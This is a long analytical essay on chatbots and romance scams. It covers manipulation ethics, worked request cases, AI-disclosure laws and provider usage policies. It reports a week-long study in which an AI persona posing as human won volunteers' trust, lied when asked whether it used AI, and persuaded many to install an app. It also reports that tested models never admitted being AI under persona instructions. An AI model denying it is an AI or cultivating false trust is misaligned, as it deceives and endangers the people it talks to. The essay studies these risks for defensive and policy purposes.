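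Only a few of these elements, such as a claim or a request for money, can appear in a message that a chatbot helps to write. The reader can't tell from the message that a claim is false, because "I'm a nurse in Leeds" looks the same whether it comes from a nurse or from a man in Poipet. Dishonesty and intention are in the sender's mind. Whether a claim is material depends on the recipient, and the request for money may come weeks later from someone else.

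### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

An emotional appeal can be wrong without being fraudulent. Philosophers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons, from coercion, which leaves them little choice. They call many of the dubious methods in between manipulation. Deception, which means causing a false belief, is a common way to manipulate people, but someone who nags a partner into agreeing may never say anything false.

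There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most proposed definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The first is hard to apply to courtship, though it seems natural. Few would call it manipulative to dress up for a date, even though people do it to make an impression and one good outfit is weak evidence of what they are like from day to day.

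Theories based on trickery give a more practical test, which is whether the feeling an appeal produces fits the facts. The philosopher Robert Noggle defended a version of this view in 1996, on which it is manipulative to try to give someone an emotion that is inappropriate to the situation. Under theories based on pressure, the test is instead what the sender will make the recipient suffer for refusing, such as weeks of sulking.

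Suppose a man who has lost his job writes to his sister: "I can't make the rent this month and I'm frightened. Could you lend me £300?" If this is true, he is persuading her, because his situation gives her a reason to help. A charity letter about a hungry child works the same way, provided the child's story is true and the charity spends the money as it promises. Pity is an appropriate response to a hungry child, and there is nothing wrong with asking a chatbot to make the letter more moving.

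Someone might write to a former partner, "After everything I gave up for you, you won't even have one coffee with me." The sender may believe every word and isn't asking for money, so this is not fraud. But the message uses guilt to pressure the recipient, who has every right to refuse. A chatbot could suggest a more honest request, such as "I miss you and I'd like to talk. If you'd rather not, I'll understand." The sender might be glad of the change, because people can be manipulative without meaning to be. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it is enough to make someone manipulative.

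An invented emergency differs from all of these because the facts are false. "My daughter is in hospital and my bank has frozen my card" would justify pity and a quick loan if it were true. If the sender has no daughter and is writing to get the money, the message is fraud. The true and false versions could be identical, and if they differed, a parent in a real emergency would have good reason to write the more urgent one.

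Some philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's hidden intentions. Radim Belohrad, for instance, holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. This describes the trust-building stage of a romance scam well. A scammer's reminder to have lunch on time contains no lie, threat or undue guilt, but it is manipulative because of the plan behind it. The definition works less well for guilt trips, since the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants. But a guilt trip is easier to recognise in a draft than a hidden plan, so a chatbot that looks for manipulative language will notice a quarrelling couple more easily than a patient scammer.

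Refusing every romantic message that could count as manipulation would also be a mistake. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are often harmless, and that falling in love may require some of both. One reply to Buss is that such behaviour isn't wrongful if a person in control of their own life would agree to it. This reply also helps distinguish courtship from fraud, since many people enjoy a date who plays slightly hard to get, but no one would agree to be courted for months so that a stranger could empty their savings account.

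### Six cases

A woman asks a chatbot to improve her dating profile, which reads "I like walking, cooking and my dog." The new version may make her sound funnier than she is, but the facts about her are still true. This is ghostwriting, and a model should help with it. The model should not claim she loves sailing just to attract more matches, because her dates would then be interested in something that isn't true.

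Next, suppose a 44-year-old man wants his dating profile to say he is 39. Small lies like this are common. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, measured and weighed 80 online daters, checked their ages and compared the results with their profiles. About four in five had misstated their height, weight or age, though mostly by small amounts. The lie is still deception, and Battisti's objection to secrecy applies fully, because the man is hiding a fact that would change some matches' decisions about him. But it isn't fraud unless he is after money or property. A model can write the rest of the profile and suggest that he give his real age. It should treat an adult who wants to pass as a teenager far more seriously, because of the danger to children.

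In the third case, a man doesn't love the woman he is seeing but wants to keep sleeping with her, and asks for a message that will convince her he does. He is lying about his state of mind and plainly acting dishonestly, but English law doesn't treat this as fraud if he wants nothing of financial value from her. She may still be hurt far more than someone who loses £50 to a fake ticket seller. If his intent is clear, a model should decline because he is deceiving her about something that matters a great deal. It could offer to help him tell her what he does want.

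A man who feigns love and asks a woman for money commits fraud. So does a man who truly adores his girlfriend but invents a hospital bill to get £2,000 from her, because the bill is false. The request for money can also come later. If a scam worker writes "I think I'm falling for you" in the second week, intending that the target will pay in the tenth, the message already seems to meet the English definition of fraud, because he is lying about his feelings for gain. The man in the third case could send the same words without committing fraud.

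A novelist asks a model for a message in which Daniel, who falsely claims to be an engineer on an oil rig, begs a widow named Ruth for money to fly home. The novelist isn't deceiving anyone, because readers know that both characters are invented, and nobody will pay for the flight. The model should write the scene and make the message convincing, because a clumsy one would make Ruth look foolish and spoil the book. A scammer could copy the message from the finished novel, but the novelist doesn't intend that, and scammers can already get plenty of similar messages from each other.

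Finally, a bank wants an example of a scam message to train staff who handle unusual transfers. The message needs to be realistic so that cashiers recognise a similar story when a customer tells them one. This isn't fraud either, and a model should help. Even if the bank sends the message to its own employees as an unannounced test, it deceives them only briefly and doesn't mean to take their money. The model can make the example more useful for training by labelling the warning signs, such as the sudden crisis and the request for secrecy. The labels also make the message slightly less convenient for a scammer to reuse.

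A scammer could send a real widow the exact plea that the novelist and the bank asked for. To tell the three requests apart, a provider would need to know who is asking, how they plan to use the message, and whether anyone is supposed to pay. The text they want written usually contains none of this information.

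## False personas and the duty to say one is an AI

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write as Elena, a 29-year-old nurse who has just moved to Lisbon, and to wish a man good morning. Elena might be a character in a novel, or a companion chatbot that the man designed himself. She might be the user, claiming to be five years younger than she is. Or she might be a fake identity created for an investment scam. The greeting could read the same in all four cases, which differ in who knows the truth about Elena.

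### Who knows that Elena is invented

If Elena is a character in a novel, both the novelist and the readers know she is invented. But if the novelist's flatmate copies her messages unchanged into a dating app, she becomes a false persona, because the people who receive them don't know this.

A companion chatbot is software that people talk to for company, and it usually has a name and a backstory. If Elena is a companion chatbot, the man knows that she is a program, and he may have chosen her job and city. He can still become very fond of her. His knowledge that she is a program is less secure than a reader's, because the conversation may go on for months, and someone young, confused or very lonely may forget it.

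A sender who embellishes herself is a real person, and her match is wrong about only some of the details. She may really be a 34-year-old nurse in Lisbon. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating* describes men who improve their dating photos with AI, one of whom called the effect "very subtle". If she does the same, her match doesn't know about it, though he may expect a little retouching from everyone. He will also see her face if they meet, which limits how much she can change in her photos.

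In a romance scam, the man believes the woman is real, but everyone on the other side knows she is invented. A meeting would expose the deception, so the scammers always give a reason for Elena to postpone it.

This man believes that Elena exists and that a human is writing her messages, and either belief can be false without the other. Only the first is false if a trafficked worker types the messages, while both are false if a chatbot sends them by itself. A real Elena could also let software answer her matches while she sleeps, in which case only the second is false. AI disclosure, which means telling a person that they are talking to an AI, directly corrects only the belief about who is writing, but a romance scam depends much more on the belief that Elena exists.

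### Paid chatters and invented members

On some subscription sites, a customer pays to exchange messages with a model whose photographs he likes, but a hired chatter writes her replies. The model is a real person and has agreed to this. Whether the chatter deceives the customer depends on what the business has told him. If it has told him that a team answers her messages, he is in much the same position as someone who writes to a pop star. If it has promised him a private chat with her, the lie is about the thing he is paying for. That is harder to defend than the feigned interest in customers at the Miami Beach nightclubs, because those customers did get their drinks.

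How a site charges also matters. *Inside the Matrix* (Shiel, 2026) investigates the Social Discovery Group's pay-per-action dating sites and how models, influencers and engagement quotas contribute to its profits. Women on four continents told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the sites had left them broke and heartbroken. A site that charges for each action earns money from the affectionate conversation itself, without the invented investment or hospital bill that a romance scammer needs. It therefore profits from a long correspondence even if the couple never meet.

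A paid chatter would ask a chatbot for the same warm replies as a scam worker. The chatter might truthfully add that the woman they are writing as exists and has consented, but a scam worker could lie and say the same.

Other dating services invented the members as well. In October 2014 the FTC (2014) announced a settlement with JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites, in its first law enforcement action against an online dating service. Users could set up a profile for free and immediately began to receive messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but they had to pay $10 to $30 a month to reply. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids". The only clue was a tiny "v" and "C" symbol on the profile page, which users were unlikely to notice or understand.

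JDI agreed to pay $616,165 in redress. The order also requires it to tell potential members clearly that they will receive messages from virtual profiles, which are not real people. JDI could therefore keep using Virtual Cupids if it disclosed what they were. In 2014 its business model probably looked unworkable under that condition, since few people would have paid $30 a month to answer a Virtual Cupid. Companion apps now sell subscriptions while making roughly the same disclosure.

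According to the FTC, employees of Ashley Madison, a site best known for arranging affairs, posed as real women and wrote to customers through "engager profiles" built from the details of members who had stopped using the site. The law firm Kelley Drye puts the number of these female profiles at 24,414. The site was short of real women, because men held about 16 million of its 19 million American profiles. Many men upgraded to a paid membership to write to someone who turned out to be an employee.

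The company and its affiliates settled for $1.6 million with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia. The case also covered the poor security that let hackers publish the details of 36 million users, so the sum was not a penalty for the fake profiles alone. The company had closed the fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014, but some Americans were still exchanging messages with foreign "fembots" until late 2015 (Fortune, 2016).

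It made little difference to the FTC that JDI's messages came from software while many of Ashley Madison's came from employees. The agency accused JDI of misrepresenting where the messages came from, and Ashley Madison of misrepresenting the profiles as real women. Either charge would also fit a site that promises a private chat with a model but has a hired chatter write the messages.

CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a case that combined the two methods. It reports that Anthropic uncovered a studio in China running more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, in which three in four profiles were AI and real people mainly handled the video calls. A studio with a good chatbot can keep a customer talking for as long as he keeps paying, whereas JDI needed only a convincing first message to sell a subscription.

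### A week with one human and one chatbot

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could keep up a false persona for a week. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its contacts, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with a human and an AI, believing both were people. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and could exchange only text. The conversations stayed platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 from 12 countries. The researchers attributed the withdrawals to lack of time or interest.

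Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had based on scam playbooks and victims' chats. People from the university played the human partners as part of their normal work, after six hours of training. The AI partner used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning. Extra software made its messages slower and less polished than a chatbot's usually are, and made it restart the conversation after a long silence.

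At the end of the week, the volunteers filled in standard trust questionnaires and gave the AI partner the higher overall score. If they had trusted both partners equally, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for trust in online communication, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. One praised it as a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

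On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading platform used in a real scam. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18 percent (about four).

A difference of six people is weak evidence, and the two requests weren't the same. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other. Nobody risked any money, and people who have joined a university study have good reason to think that an app their partner suggests will be safe. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would have held a stranger's attention during contact, when scammers lose many of their targets.

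The human partners may also have been easy to beat. They had two days of training and no particular reason to care whether they got anyone to install the puzzle, while a scam worker practises for months and may suffer for failing. The researchers accept that real scammers would probably do better, but point out that their volunteers were probably more used to technology than most targets, so the AI might also have done better with other people.

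The experiment therefore shows that educated adults could talk to a chatbot for a week, believe it was a person and like it, which is much of what building trust involves. It doesn't establish that chatbots are better than scammers at gaining trust.

Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, it could blame a bad memory and continue the conversation. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

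The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Picking the AI out of a pair is also much easier than suspecting a lone correspondent, although the volunteers would have got only about 11 right by guessing. The result suggests that most of them had noticed some oddities and explained them away, but stopped doing so once they knew an AI was involved. This is some evidence in favour of disclosure, since a warning on the first day might have prevented a good deal of misplaced trust.

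### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

The volunteer's partner lied to her because the researchers had told it to deny being an AI. Providers expected their models to admit being an AI when asked, so Gressel and colleagues tested that safeguard separately. They gave the persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions, 20 times each. One was "Are you a bot?", and another added that the person wasn't comfortable talking to an AI that pretended to be human. None of the 300 answers contained an admission.

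This result is now historical. Newer models have replaced all three, and the researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025. They tested only one set of instructions, so even in 2025 the result didn't mean that these models would deny being an AI under every persona. The Chinese studio's apps show that a company could still pass off AI profiles as people in 2026, but that doesn't establish how a current model answers a direct question, since a customer may never ask one.

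Gressel and colleagues also suggest that suspicious users could give their chat partner a task that humans do better than chatbots, such as certain kinds of counting or spatial puzzles. This advice goes out of date quickly because models keep improving at such tasks. It is even less useful against scam compounds, where a human worker can do the task.

### Disclosure laws now in force

The broadest disclosure duty is in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Companies must design any AI system that talks directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the act's rules for high-risk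 systems until at least December 2027 but left this duty in place.

The act uses the word "provider" more broadly than AI companies usually do. It means whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A firm that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model is the provider of that app and must make sure the app discloses that it is an AI. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) notes that the article doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models themselves, but encourages the companies that make them to help. So if a scam group built its own chatbot and aimed it at Europeans, the duty to disclose would fall mainly on the group.

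The guidelines interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. A character in a single-player video game can qualify, because the player knows that no other human is taking part. A chatbot with a human profile picture is much less likely to qualify. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission thinks AI companions will probably need to repeat it periodically, because users may become attached to them. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and JDI's small symbol surely wouldn't either. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks, so a chatbot that answered as the three models did in 2025 would break the rule.

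The Commission approved this text on 20 July. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after they were formally adopted, once all the translations were ready. By early November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered more than 20 language versions. Article 50 was binding in the meantime.

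Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone who uses AI professionally must label deepfakes, a rule that seems to cover a scam compound's face-swapped video calls.

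Two American states have narrower laws, written for companion chatbots. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must tell them again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) makes no exception for users who already know this. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

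California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must give a disclosure in any case, and a reminder at least every three hours during long conversations. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

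The California law might also apply to some fake dating profiles. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. An AI-run profile on a dating app seems to fit that description, and it is meant to mislead a reasonable person. If the courts agree and the company behind the profile can be found, a Californian deceived by it could sue the company.

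### What disclosure can and cannot stop

None of these duties to disclose an AI applies to a person who reads a chatbot's draft and sends it as their own message. The European guidelines cover only direct contact between the system and the recipient. The Commission excludes AI output that a human has properly reviewed and sent, and gives the example of customer service staff who use AI to help write to customers. A worker in Myanmar who checks ChatGPT's reply and pastes it into WhatsApp therefore has no duty under Article 50 to say that an AI wrote it. The same is true of the shy woman who wants a warm answer about a burnt dinner, whose messages European lawmakers presumably didn't want to regulate.

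The exclusion has limits, and the Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty. A worker who runs several chats at once and pastes in replies without reading them could hardly claim to have reviewed them properly. But his part in the fraud is already a more serious legal problem than the missing AI notice.

A law could require everyone to label messages that a chatbot helped to write. Honest people would be the main ones to obey it, and it would hurt them, because recipients find a sender less warm when they learn that AI helped. Scammers would leave the label off. Once people were used to seeing labels, they might take an unlabelled message as proof that a person had written it, and trust scammers more than they do now.

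Hidden marks in the text look more promising, because the sender doesn't have to cooperate. A mark might survive when the worker copies and pastes the message. But European law doesn't require a mark when the AI only helps with standard editing, which may cover much of the polishing scam workers ask for. A reply about cereal is also too short to leave much room for a mark, and a worker can reword it. Even a perfect mark would show only that an AI had helped. The shy woman's message would have one too, and her match might wrongly conclude that she was a scammer.

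Disclosure wouldn't necessarily stop a scam that uses a chatbot openly. In Date Bait, a chatbot played the receptionist of a fake dating agency before human "mentors" took the men's money. It could have introduced itself as the agency's AI assistant, as many real businesses' chatbots do, and many of the men might have gone on to the mentor anyway, because they would still have believed in the agency and the women.

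Disclosure laws are more likely to work on companies that have a name, a bank account and customers they want to keep. A companion app's maker can add a notice cheaply, and has good reason to if each omission might cost it $1,000. A dating service that fills its pages with AI profiles now risks breaking these laws as well as the older rules against deceiving consumers. If it employs people to write as invented members instead, the older rules still apply, as they did to Ashley Madison.

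Disclosure could also make scams more expensive if providers built it into their models so that no deployer could switch it off. A gang could then no longer leave a chatbot alone with a target for weeks, because the target might ask whether it was human and get an honest answer. The gang would need a worker to read and send each reply, as most compounds already seem to do. This would remove much of what the gang hoped to gain from automation, but it wouldn't help the people whom the compounds force to do that work. It also wouldn't expose the scam to a target who asked whether he was talking to a real person, since the worker could truthfully say yes.

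## What provider policies say about romance, personas and scams

European disclosure law doesn't cover a scam worker who reads a chatbot's reply and pastes it into WhatsApp, but the provider's usage policy does. The policy also gives the provider more freedom than a prosecutor has, because the provider doesn't have to prove in court what the user intended. Anthropic may limit or close an account if it suspects a violation, and OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users or anyone else.

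### Fraud

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The same passage forbids using OpenAI's services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, but it doesn't mention romance or dating. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, teenagers, high-stakes uses and national security but none on fraud, so the wording on scams is probably older than the policy's date suggests.

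Anthropic's policy, which shows no effective date, goes into more detail. Users may not "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" fraud, scams or social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, information or access. The word "facilitate" is useful against scam compounds because much of what they ask for isn't a message to a target. A request to assign desks and dormitory beds in a scam centre contains no lie, but it helps the scam operate. Anthropic also forbids practices that exploit people because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". That could cover targeting lonely widowers, although its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection.

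Other providers' policies are briefer. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". SpaceXSI, which used to publish its policy under the name xAI, puts defrauding and scamming in the same line as espionage and hacking in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot Grok. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans "generating, promoting, or furthering fraud". People can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta may have no account to close when someone breaks that rule.

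None of these companies defines a scam in its AI policy, but Meta defines one in its rules for Facebook. Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* describes romance fraud as a fraudulent attempt to start a relationship online by "seeking non-sexual companionship or relationship and offering or asking for money". A message asking a widow for £500 to fly home fits this definition, but a good-morning message from the same scammer doesn't. A tip about a trading app fits only if a moderator treats the investment as money given in exchange for the relationship. Meta partly covers this gap with a second list of things that its moderators need more information to judge, which includes fake personas set up to defraud someone.

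The companies do share the aim of fighting online scams. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Match Group, which owns Tinder, were among the firms that joined Meta in signing a voluntary accord against them, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026).

### Flirtation and sexual content

None of the five AI policies bans flirtation between adults. Anthropic's comes closest, because it forbids "erotic chats", depictions of sex acts and content about fetishes. A woman could ask Claude for an anniversary text that reads "I keep thinking about Saturday night. Come home early." If she asked it to describe the sex she and her husband would have when he got home, she would be breaking the rules. Google also bans sexually explicit content, such as content made for sexual gratification. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited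 Use Policy* listed "sexual chatbots" as an example, but the current version does not.

OpenAI's policy has no general ban on erotica for adults. It forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors or exposes them to sexual content. Whether ChatGPT will write an erotic scene depends separately on how OpenAI trains it. SpaceXSI forbids pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children, but not erotic conversation as such. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, found that the company's Grok companion characters would take part in "uncensored erotic roleplay", and that even companions built for teenagers could end up producing explicit content.

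Inworld AI, a smaller company that makes software for AI characters, has the rule most likely to prohibit flirtation. It tells developers not to build tools that may be inappropriate for minors, including tools with "sexually explicit or suggestive content". A strict moderator could call plenty of flirting suggestive. The answer is much simpler if the user is a child. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that Meta deleted parts of its internal guidelines that had allowed chatbots to flirt with children.

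Rules on sexual content do little to stop romance scams. The messages that victims gave Gressel and colleagues were about lunch and dreams of a family, and every provider's sexual content policy would permit them. The anniversary text is more likely to conflict with those policies, even though it doesn't deceive the husband about who wants him home or why.

### Invented people and undisclosed chatbots

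Most providers have a rule against impersonation, but several of these rules are worded to cover only real people. Google forbids impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive. Meta's rule for Llama 3 covers impersonating "another individual without consent". OpenAI's wording in 2024 was similar, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), which compared four providers. These rules cover a scammer who uses a soldier's name and photographs, but not one who poses as Elena, the invented nurse in Lisbon, because there is no real person whose consent the scammer needed. A provider with such a rule would have to rely on its ban on fraud instead, and in the early weeks it may see no evidence of fraud.

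Anthropic's rule does cover Elena. It bars users from creating fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where content comes from, or to convince them they are "interacting with a human when they are not". The first part applies when a worker in a compound types Elena's messages, and both parts apply when a chatbot sends them on its own. Anthropic makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which protects novelists. In 2024 the rule covered fake personas only if the user acted "without consent or legal right". Anthropic has since removed that condition, which made little sense for an imaginary person. SpaceXSI's policy also covers Elena, since it forbids creating fake accounts and materially misrepresenting identities.

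OpenAI now forbids "impersonation" without saying of whom. An invented person may or may not count, but "deceit" covers her in any case.

Anthropic has the clearest rule on AI disclosure. Any consumer-facing chatbot or agent that talks directly to outside users must tell them that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI had a similar rule in February 2023, but its current usage policies have no general one. A chatbot that claims to be human surely counts as deceit, but one that never raises the subject is a harder case. OpenAI's policy leaves more of that case to the law than Anthropic's does, as do Meta's terms for developers who use its newer models through an API. According to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta makes developers responsible for labelling AI content wherever the law requires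 it.

The appeals column below covers only what each company promises in its policy, or in Google's case on the policy's help page.

| Policy | Fraud | False personas | Sexual content for adults | AI disclosure | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans deceit, fraud and scams | Bans "impersonation" | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content; no general ban on erotica | No general rule | Yes |
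| Anthropic | Bans committing, aiding or writing content for scams | Bans fake personas that mislead people about origin or pass as human | Bans sex acts, fetish content and erotic chats | Required of consumer-facing chatbots | None mentioned |
| Google | Bans frauds, scams and other deception | Bans deceptive impersonation of an individual | Bans explicit content | Bans deceptive claims that only a human made the content | Yes |
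| SpaceXSI | Bans defrauding and scamming | Bans fake accounts and misrepresented identities | Bans pornographic likenesses; no general ban on erotica | Bans a lack of transparency about AI use | None mentioned |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Bans fraud | Bans impersonating someone without consent | Bans "sexual solicitation" | Bans presenting output as human-generated | None mentioned |

### The policies read literally

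Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a love letter that thanks her boyfriend for a scarf and says she wears it every day, though she hates it. OpenAI bans this kind of deceit, and it also counts as one of Google's "other deceptive actions". Anthropic's clause on scams has no such catch-all, but elsewhere its policy forbids creating "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person". That wording covers a dating profile in which a 44-year-old man says he is 39.

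OpenAI's wording allows it to treat a white lie as a violation. No sensible moderator would close an account over one, but users have to trust OpenAI not to enforce the rule that way. Lawyers commonly read a vague word in light of its neighbours, and "deceit" appears next to "fraud" and "scams". But the item just above it in OpenAI's list is academic dishonesty, which usually takes nobody's money, so the list as a whole isn't confined to financial harm. Anthropic's rule comes under a heading about disinformation, which suggests that the company had rumours and propaganda in mind.

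Ghostwriting raises a similar problem. Anthropic forbids users to "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". This probably refers to essays, reports and job applications, since people don't normally submit love letters. But the two earlier versions of this rule were about plagiarism and "academic dishonesty", and the current one omits the word "academic". Read literally, it could apply to a husband who signs cards that Claude wrote. His wife might have good reason to complain, but it is hard to see why Anthropic would want to enforce the rule in that case.

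Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited using results in a way "intended to convince a natural person that they are communicating with a natural person". That wording would have covered the shy woman who asks for a warm reply, since she wants her match to believe he is communicating with a person, even though he is. In June 2024 Anthropic added the words "when they are not", which solved this problem, but the policy still barred "presenting results as human-generated". The current policy drops that phrase.

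OpenAI (2023) used much the same phrase, barring users from representing that output was "human-generated when it is not", and Meta has a similar rule for Llama 3. It isn't clear whether someone breaks such a rule by sending a chatbot's draft under their own name without comment. Google's current wording is clearer because it applies only to people who deceptively claim that content was "created solely by a human". Under that rule, the shy woman can send a reply that Gemini drafted. She has a problem only if her match asks whether she wrote it herself and she says she wrote every word.

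SpaceXSI seems to demand more. It prohibits "not being transparent regarding your use of AI", which would cover her silence. But the company lists this among examples of failing to comply with laws or regulations, so it may apply only where the law requires disclosure. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) was gentler, with an instruction to disclose AI assistance "as applicable". That wording doesn't make clear whether she would have had to disclose AI help with a joke about cereal.

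OpenAI also has stricter guidance for software that acts on a user's behalf. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells people not to use the agent for "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". Someone who let the agent answer dating-app matches overnight would be breaking this rule unless they told the matches. That seems reasonable, since the matches would be talking to software. But the word "tasks" could also cover a message that the agent drafts and the user reads and sends.

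OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on manipulation. OpenAI forbids anyone to use its services to manipulate people, so its policy covers a message that guilts a former partner into meeting for coffee. Anthropic's main rule on manipulative techniques applies to people who develop, deploy or support a product or service that uses them. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for logging off might break that rule. One person's sulky text would not, though it could still break Anthropic's rule against shaming or bullying people if it were cruel enough.

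### From banned applications to rules about conduct

OpenAI's early rules were mainly about which products developers could build. In the oldest entry in its changelog, from February 2021, OpenAI clarified that developers could not make tweet and Instagram generators. In other entries from that year, it mentioned requirements for particular cases and lists of uses it would almost always approve or disallow. Such lists made sense when developers had to describe an application and wait for approval, because OpenAI knew what each product was for.

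In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications, saying it would monitor for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and soon millions of people were using the model without describing a product to OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), updated on 15 February, still had a list of disallowed uses, and one item banned "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps". The ban was presumably aimed at businesses, not at someone who pasted a match's message into ChatGPT, but the policy applied to all users and didn't spell this out. Under that rule, Tinder would have needed special permission to build its flirting game on OpenAI's models. OpenAI later removed the ban on dating apps, but this didn't help scammers, because the same list separately banned "fraudulent or deceptive activity", which would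 have covered a fake dating agency like the one in Date Bait.

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in January 2024. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, notes that the new version banned GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship". GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share through OpenAI's store. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, still found many AI girlfriends in the store, and OpenAI replied that it removed rule-breaking GPTs "as we see them".

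Because this ban covered only GPTs, developers who used the API had to work out which rules applied. In *Is it against the rules to create an AI girlfriends app?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether a "dating coaching app" was allowed. The answer quoted OpenAI's rules on sexually suggestive tools and romantic GPTs, neither of which mentions dating coaches. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate lists of rules with one set for all its products. The current policy bans neither dating apps nor romantic companions.

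Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its September 2023 policy listed prohibited business uses, such as parole decisions, political campaigning and automated decisions about loans, but the list didn't include dating. The June 2024 version replaced that list with standards for every user, and the current policy adds that Anthropic does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A dating or companion company can therefore build on Claude if it discloses the AI, avoids erotic chats and doesn't invent members. The Chinese studio that Anthropic uncovered would break these rules by presenting AI profiles as real people, but it could run an honest dating app.

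Anthropic also widened its rule on fraud. In 2024 it banned content for scams that could cause "direct financial or psychological harm", a condition the current rule doesn't include. Under the 2024 wording, a scam worker could have argued, though weakly, that a reminder to eat lunch causes no direct harm.

Neither company has made the change completely. OpenAI still bans real money gambling and political campaigning whether or not anyone is deceived, and Anthropic still bans sexual material between consenting adults. But for romance, both now mostly judge a product or person by what they do to other people. This is fairer to honest dating companies but harder for the provider to enforce, because scammers, unlike dating apps, don't disclose what they are doing.

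### Broad or narrow wording

Supporters of broad wording can point out that in romance scams, compounds have low-level workers make contact and build trust, and messages at those stages rarely ask for money. If a provider adopted Meta's definition of romance fraud and applied it message by message, it would miss most of those workers. A plain ban on "scams" lets the provider act on the whole scheme, including the translated small talk and the staff rota, once it learns the purpose of the small talk from WhatsApp or its own investigators. Scammers also change their methods quickly, and they could use a detailed definition to work out what to avoid. For example, workers whose bosses already have them remove em dashes could easily remove the word "money" too.

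Broad wording can also protect people whom fraud law doesn't. For example, OpenAI's ban on deceit gives the company grounds to stop a man who pretends to love a woman only so that she will keep sleeping with him.

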